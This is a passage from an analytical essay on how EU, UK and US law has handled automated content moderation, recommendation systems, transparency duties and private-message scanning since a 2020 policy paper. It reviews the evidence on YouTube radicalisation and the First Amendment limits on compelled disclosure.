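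The practical effect may be smaller than the wording suggests. Vargas Penagos cites the legal scholar María Barral Martínez, who considers filters "a de facto must" for companies that want to avoid liability, especially when deadlines are short. Meta has disclosed in a report required by this regulation that it uses upload filters to find terrorist content.

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 law on the duties of online platforms, comes closest to what Llansó and colleagues wanted. Article 8 forbids governments from imposing a general duty to monitor users' content, a ban the EU has had since 2000. Under Article 7, companies that voluntarily search for illegal material do not lose their liability protection just for doing so. The European Parliament's civil liberties committee wanted to go further and ban upload filters, except against bots and against content that a court or qualified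 staff had already found manifestly illegal. The final law did not include this ban. There is no evidence that the 2020 paper influenced any of these decisions.

The Court of Justice opened a large gap in Article 8 in October 2019, when it ruled on the Austrian politician Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek's case against Facebook. Under the ruling, a court that has declared a post illegal may order a platform to block identical posts and posts with an equivalent meaning, whoever uploads them. Software has to check every post to find them. The judges reasoned that a platform would not have to make its own legal assessment, because automated tools could do the search. Vargas Penagos objects that the platform still decides how to set up the tool, and that such tools are poor at recognising when journalists and academics repeat the illegal words to discuss them.

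### The United Kingdom

British legislators departed further from the paper's advice. The Online Safety Act 2023 lets the regulator, Ofcom, use its codes of practice to recommend "proactive technology" for public content, meaning tools that look for illegal content before anyone reports it. In its first codes on illegal content, in force since March 2025, Ofcom recommends that certain large or risky services use hash matching to detect known child abuse images. A company may choose another method, but a company that follows the codes has met its legal duty, so filtering is the legally safe choice.

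That first measure falls within the exception that Llansó and colleagues noted. In June 2025, Ofcom consulted on proposals that went well beyond it, including hash matching for terrorist content and for intimate images shared without consent, and tools to detect previously unknown abuse images, fraud and encouragement of suicide. Services would have to assess whether sufficiently accurate technology was available and, if so, use it. This is close to the negligence argument of 2020, but adds a test of accuracy.

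### Scanning private messages

The EU's longest dispute about automated detection concerns child abuse material, which was supposed to be the easy case. The proposed law is disputed because it covers private messages as well as public posts. The Commission's proposal of May 2022 would have extended to end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read. Rudl (2026) recounts in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* that the Parliament rejected that part, as did the member states after years of talks.

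In November 2025 the Council, which represents the governments, also dropped the explicit obligation to scan all private messages. *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (Tsai, 2025) quotes a press report in which critics said the new text would reward or penalise services according to whether they scanned "voluntarily". If the critics are right, the text would create a version of the conditional protection that Llansó and colleagues had warned about.

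Voluntary scanning depends on a temporary exemption from EU privacy law. The exemption lapsed on 3 April 2026 after the institutions failed to agree on an extension. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snapchat announced the next day that they would continue scanning anyway, according to Agence Europe's *Despite expiry of ePrivacy derogation* (2026). CADE's *Council of the EU approves interim rules to resume voluntary detection* (2026) reports that the Council approved a new exemption on 23 July. It runs until April 2028. It does not cover end-to-end encrypted apps, according to Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026).

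The remaining dispute over the EU's Chat Control fits badly with the paper's preference for voluntary filters over compulsory ones, because the voluntary option would scan more people. According to Meister (2026), in *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase*, the Council wants to let services scan everybody voluntarily, while the Parliament wants to make them scan suspects. The Parliament would limit searches to known material and specific users, with a judge's approval. According to a leaked German diplomatic cable, summarised by anoni.net in *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), at least nine governments want voluntary scanning to also cover new images and the grooming of children.

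The Parliament's compulsory searches look less dangerous to free expression and privacy than the Council's voluntary ones, because they would affect far fewer people and a judge would have to approve each one. Stefan von Raumer, president of the German Bar Association, similarly said that mass surveillance without suspicion does not become compatible with the rule of law just because providers do it voluntarily (quoted in Reuter, 2026, *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*). Nearly 600 scientists have also urged the EU to abandon indiscriminate scanning, according to the campaigner Breyer (2026) in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*.

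The outcome was still open on 5 December 2026. According to Reuter, the Irish presidency of the Council had just proposed removing the explicit protection for encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The bar association fears this would allow software on people's phones to check messages before they are encrypted. The negotiators planned to finish on 8 December. If they fail, the temporary exemption will continue to apply.

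## Transparency, appeals and ranking: what the paper asked for and what followed

In return for the freedom to automate, Llansó and colleagues expected companies to disclose how they use their tools and how the tools affect users. Their priority was getting companies to share data for research, and they wanted governments to settle whether American and European privacy law really prevents this. They also wanted people to be able to examine contested automated decisions, and companies to correct both the wrong decisions and the systems that produced them.

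They also recommended risk assessments, in which a company studies how a product or policy might harm human rights. The assessments would also count the harm done by the remedy. A company that measured only the spread of terrorist propaganda would nearly always find that more filtering reduced the risk, because it would not count the news reports it deleted.

Their last proposal, "freedom of expression by design", borrows from privacy engineering, where developers build protections into a product from the start, for instance by collecting less data. Llansó and colleagues suggested applying the idea to training data, labelling and how companies deploy their tools, but they admitted that it was in its infancy and didn't describe what such a system would look like.

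Most of these requests are only general principles. The paper does not specify a measure of error, set a deadline for appeals or propose a regulator. For disclosure, it refers readers to a companion paper.

### The detail in the companion paper

In that companion paper, *Transparency Requirements for Digital Social Media Platforms* (2020), Mark MacCarthy of Georgetown University proposed a regulator to supervise disclosure by the largest social media companies. The companies would publish the accuracy of their software and human reviewers for each type of violation. An overall average could conceal that a tool recognises pornography well but hate speech badly. The companies would also report how often a second review reversed the first.

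MacCarthy also criticised figures like the one Zuckerberg gave the Senate, which show the share of removed content that software found before users complained. Suppose a site contains 1,000 posts that break a rule. Software finds 95, users report five, and nobody notices the other 900. The company can truthfully report a "proactive" rate of 95 per cent, although its software caught fewer than one in ten of the violations. MacCarthy proposed estimating the total number of violations from an independent sample and using that as the denominator.

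Access to data would depend on who was asking. The public would see rules, procedures and statistics. Researchers approved by the regulator would also get technical descriptions of the algorithms and anonymised records. The most sensitive commercial and personal data would normally stay with the regulator.

Social Science One, a project that Facebook announced in 2018 to share data with academics, shows why the privacy question needed an answer. The project awarded its first grants in April 2019, but Facebook, citing privacy, didn't give many researchers the promised data on shared web links. The project had first relied on k-anonymity, which strips out details until each record looks the same as several others. Researchers urged Facebook to switch to differential privacy, which adds random noise so that the published results reveal little about any one person. That protects users better,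 but the noise can obscure results for small groups, which studies of bias often need to examine.

### The Santa Clara Principles

Llansó had already helped to develop more concrete demands, the Santa Clara Principles of May 2018. Under these principles, companies should publish the numbers of their removals and suspensions, notify each affected user, and provide a robust appeal. Apple, Facebook, Google, Reddit and Twitter all endorsed them, among others, but very few companies fully met them, according to the coalition behind the principles. Companies could endorse the principles without following them, which is a good argument for the regulator that MacCarthy wanted.

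A second version followed in December 2021, after the coalition had consulted more than 50 organisations and individuals. The coalition had noticed that companies increasingly demoted posts instead of removing them, and that some had suspended appeals during the pandemic while relying more on software. As EFF quotes it, the new text accepts automated removal only where a company has "sufficiently high confidence" in the quality and accuracy of the process, whether or not people review the results. This is stricter than the 2020 paper, which accepted voluntary automation with safeguards, though the new text also sets no numerical threshold.

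The coalition warned that regulations codifying its principles would need frequent revision and might become obsolete.

### How a feed chooses, and why no ranking is neutral

The second half of the 2020 paper concerns recommendation systems. As Llansó and colleagues describe it, a system builds a profile of each user from clicks, likes, reading habits and the behaviour of similar people. It then scores each available item by how closely its characteristics match the profile.

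In a much simplified recommendation system, a user's profile might be 0.8 for politics and 0.2 for football. A purely political video scores 0.8 and a football video 0.2, so the political one ranks first. If the operator also rewards videos that keep people watching, an angry political video may rank above a calm one. Somebody has to decide which characteristics count, how much weight each gets and whether success means time spent, satisfaction or something else. Because of these choices, Llansó and colleagues say that no recommendation system can be neutral.

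The supply of content is also lopsided. For example, few people bother to make videos arguing that the earth is round. Manipulators can also exploit "data voids", which are search terms with few existing results, by filling them with their own material.

For the same reason, the authors opposed laws requiring neutrality or political balance, such as the one Senator Josh Hawley had proposed in the United States. A rule against discrimination may conflict with a rule in favour of diversity, since promoting a wider range of sources means treating some differently. They warned that governments risk censorship when they prescribe what to demote, and propaganda when they prescribe what to promote.

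Llansó and her co-authors considered demotion comparable to removal because it can also deprive a speaker of an audience, often without the speaker finding out. This is convincing when a post almost disappears from view, but less so when it loses a tenth of its readers. Ranking always places some posts below others, so a company can't offer an appeal over every position in every feed. The safeguards make most sense where a company lowers a post as a penalty.

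As a remedy, Llansó and colleagues preferred giving users choices, such as picking between ranking methods or moving a slider to see more from the other side of politics. They acknowledged that many people don't know about such settings or care to use them, and that some would choose extremist material. They also suggested media literacy programmes, and incentives for companies to depend less on advertising, which rewards whatever keeps people on the site.

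### Did YouTube radicalise its viewers?

Much of the paper's evidence about ranking comes from YouTube. Guillaume Chaslot, a former YouTube engineer, developed a way to record the site's recommendations on popular topics. He reached anti-vaccine conspiracy theories within a few steps of "vaccine facts", and a search for "the pope" led to videos that called him satanic. Jonas Kaiser and Adrian Rauchfleisch reported that YouTube directed viewers of the right-wing party Alternative für Deutschland to the far more extreme NPD. Llansó and colleagues admitted that Chaslot's samples were not representative. Both studies also provide more evidence of what YouTube offered than of what people watched.

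For the largest study they cited, journalists at two Dutch news organisations, *de Volkskrant* and *De Correspondent*, collected 660,000 videos from 1,500 channels, 120 million reactions and 15 million recommendations. They found a close network of right-wing channels, and some frequent commenters whose comments became more radical over a year. But when the journalists tried to measure the effect of the recommendations, their results were inconclusive and they didn't publish them. That effect is what bears most directly on the question, so the paper's statement that other studies "corroborated" Chaslot is too strong.

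Contrary evidence appears only in an endnote. Mark Ledwich and Anna Zaitsev concluded in 2019 that YouTube's algorithm favoured mainstream sources and did not radicalise people. Their study had its own serious weakness because they collected recommendations without logging in, so they could not see what YouTube suggested to people with a history of watching extreme videos.

In *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*, Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) recorded the browsing of 1,181 Americans in 2020. A small group accounted for most viewing of extremist channels. Its members tended to already have high levels of racial and gender resentment, and many reached the videos through subscriptions or links from other sites. YouTube rarely recommended such videos to people who didn't already follow similar channels.

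Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) came closer to isolating the algorithm's effect in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. They had automated accounts watch the same videos as real users. Some accounts then kept watching what the user had watched, while others followed YouTube's recommendations. On average, the accounts that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos, and the difference was largest for heavy partisan viewers. The users' own choices had apparently done more than the algorithm to keep them watching partisan videos.

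These are better tests than any available to Llansó and colleagues, and they support the paper's advice not to blame algorithms alone. However, they can't rule out that YouTube's recommendations were at fault in 2018. The company announced in January 2019 that it would recommend less borderline content, so Chaslot may have been right about the earlier system.

### What the working group took up

The Transatlantic Working Group cited the paper twice in its final report of June 2020. One citation supports the observation that platforms increasingly rely on AI together with human reviewers. The other accompanies a recommendation that disclosure should cover the algorithms that rank and recommend content as well as those that moderate it. The group also adopted the phrase "freedom of expression by design" without crediting the paper for it.

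The Transatlantic Working Group went much further on enforcement than Llansó and her co-authors. It recommended mandatory transparency under a regulator that could audit companies and penalise repeated failures. It also adopted a version of MacCarthy's three tiers of access. Companies would have to tell users which rule they had broken and whether the decision was automated.

The group proposed two new kinds of institution to hear disputes or advise on them. Social media councils, independent of any one company, could recommend standards or review selected cases. The group did not think Facebook's Oversight Board qualified, because Facebook had chosen its members. In e-courts, specially trained magistrates would rule quickly and entirely online on cases involving the law or fundamental rights. Public money or a levy on platforms would pay for these courts.

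The e-court is the more principled idea, since only a court can properly decide what the law forbids. But it's hard to see how it could handle the 1.4 million appeals that Facebook's hate speech removals alone drew in one quarter of 2019. The proposal allowed no further appeal to the general courts, which would save time but remove the usual way to correct hasty rulings. The group sensibly suggested testing it in one country first.

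### The same requests in European law

The Digital Services Act turned most of these requests into legal duties. Some apply to online platforms generally, with exemptions for small companies, and the most demanding apply only to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

| Request | Duty under the DSA |
|---|---|
| Disclosure of automated tools and their effects | Companies report the purpose, accuracy and possible error rate of automated moderation; the largest break accuracy down by EU language |
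| Notice to the user, from the Santa Clara Principles | The company gives reasons for removing or demoting a post or cutting off payments, and discloses any use of automation |
| Human review of contested decisions | Qualified staff supervise complaints, which software alone may not decide |
| Independent redress, from the Transatlantic Working Group | Users can go to a certified outside body, but its decisions do not bind the company |
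| Choice of ranking | The largest services offer at least one option that does not use profiling |
| Risk assessments that include expression | The largest services assess risks to fundamental rights, including free expression, every year |
| Data for research | Approved researchers can request internal data to study systemic risks; others can seek access to public data |

The close match doesn't show that the paper influenced the law. Many people were making the same requests, and a report to the French government had proposed tiered disclosure and research access in May 2019, before the Bellagio meeting. MacCarthy himself built on that report.

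The DSA's approach to demotion is workable. A company must explain its decision when it demotes a post for being illegal or breaking the company's rules, but not each time the ordinary ranking changes. It must also publish the main criteria for ordinary ranking.

### Do the duties work?

The error rates are the weakest part so far. The DSA doesn't define accuracy or error, so companies can choose flattering measures. Facebook's reversal rate for nudity in late 2024 was tiny as a share of all decisions but large as a share of appeals. Finding the true error rate would require an independent check of a random sample, including posts the software left alone. The Commission has since issued common templates for the reports, and companies began collecting data for them in July 2025. The templates should make comparison easier, but they can't correct for a bad sample.

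Companies must also send their statements of reasons to a public database. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2025), in *The DSA's Transparency Database*, examined 353 million records that eight large social networks submitted in the database's first 100 days. They compared the records with the companies' transparency reports and found many inconsistencies, most of all at X. Despite their number, the records were not reliable enough to establish how much moderation was automated.

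Appeals have had more visible results. According to the Commission, outside dispute bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and overturned about half of the decisions in the cases they closed. This suggests that the companies' internal reviews miss many mistakes, but not that half of all moderation is wrong, because people who take a case that far probably have better cases than most. The disputes are also a tiny fraction of the millions of decisions that companies make.

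EFF is more pessimistic about moderation in languages other than Europe's best-served ones. According to leaked Meta documents it cites, the company's terrorism detection wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic content 77 per cent of the time. Five years later, EFF writes, researchers in the region report that moderation is still overzealous and that ways to seek a remedy "have all but collapsed". A right to human review does little for users if the company employs too few people who read their language.

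In October 2025, a judge in Amsterdam ordered Meta to let Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram choose a feed ranked without profiling, and to preserve that choice. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom had brought the case. The option already existed, but it was hard to find and the apps switched back to the profiled feed. Llansó and colleagues had worried that users would overlook settings, but they had not considered that a company might offer a choice and then undo it.

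Researchers waited longest, for access to data. In August 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that many of them used to follow public posts. The DSA's detailed rules for requesting internal data took effect only on 29 October 2025, more than five years after the paper had made such data its priority. That month, the Commission reached the preliminary view that Meta and TikTok had made access to public data too burdensome. It also objected that Meta's appeals did not let users fully explain why they disagreed, although MacCarthy had recommended in 2020 that users be able to do so.

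In December 2025 the Commission imposed its first fine under the DSA, €120 million on X. It found that X had obstructed researchers' access to public data, and it also faulted X's archive of advertisements and its blue verification badges. This enforcement came two years after the investigation began, and researchers can't recover data about an election that has already passed.

### The American objection

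MacCarthy had argued that disclosure avoids the free speech problems of compulsory removal. American courts have been less sure, because the First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it, and a transparency report is a kind of speech.

Under the Supreme Court's 1985 *Zauderer* decision, states may require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about their services, unless the requirement is unjustified or unduly burdensome. Judges disagree about how far this rule applies to social media. In 2022 one federal appeals court blocked a Florida law that required a thorough explanation of every moderation decision, because the burden and potential penalties could discourage companies from moderating at all. Another appeals court upheld a similar requirement in Texas.

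In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court set aside both rulings and told the lower courts to consider whether the required explanations unduly burden the platforms' own expression. The majority also treated curating feeds such as Facebook's as expressive activity. This gives legal support to the paper's view that rules on ranking need safeguards like those for removal. However, the Court was protecting the companies' speech, while Llansó and colleagues were mainly concerned with users.

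Two months later, in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, a federal appeals court ruled against the part of a California law that made companies report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The judges reasoned that this forced companies to take positions on controversial subjects, which went beyond neutral disclosure. California agreed in 2025 not to enforce those provisions.

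Eric Goldman, a law professor, adds in *The Constitutionality of Mandating Editorial Transparency* (2022) that officials have to second-guess a company's decisions to check whether it has explained them truthfully. A hostile government could use such investigations to punish a platform for its politics.

One reply is that the law already requires companies to give investors accurate accounts and forbids them to deceive customers, and nobody regards that as censorship. To guard against political abuse, MacCarthy would also have barred the regulator from using its powers to favour a political side and let courts review its rules. The analogy with accounting is only partly persuasive, because auditors can agree on a company's revenue much more easily than on whether a joke is hateful.

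A duty to report how many decisions a company reversed under its own rules therefore looks easier to defend in the United States than a duty to define hate speech or justify every deletion. But even reporting an error rate can raise Goldman's problem if a government official decides which removals were errors. Independent researchers could make those judgments instead, but American law still gives them no general right to the data.
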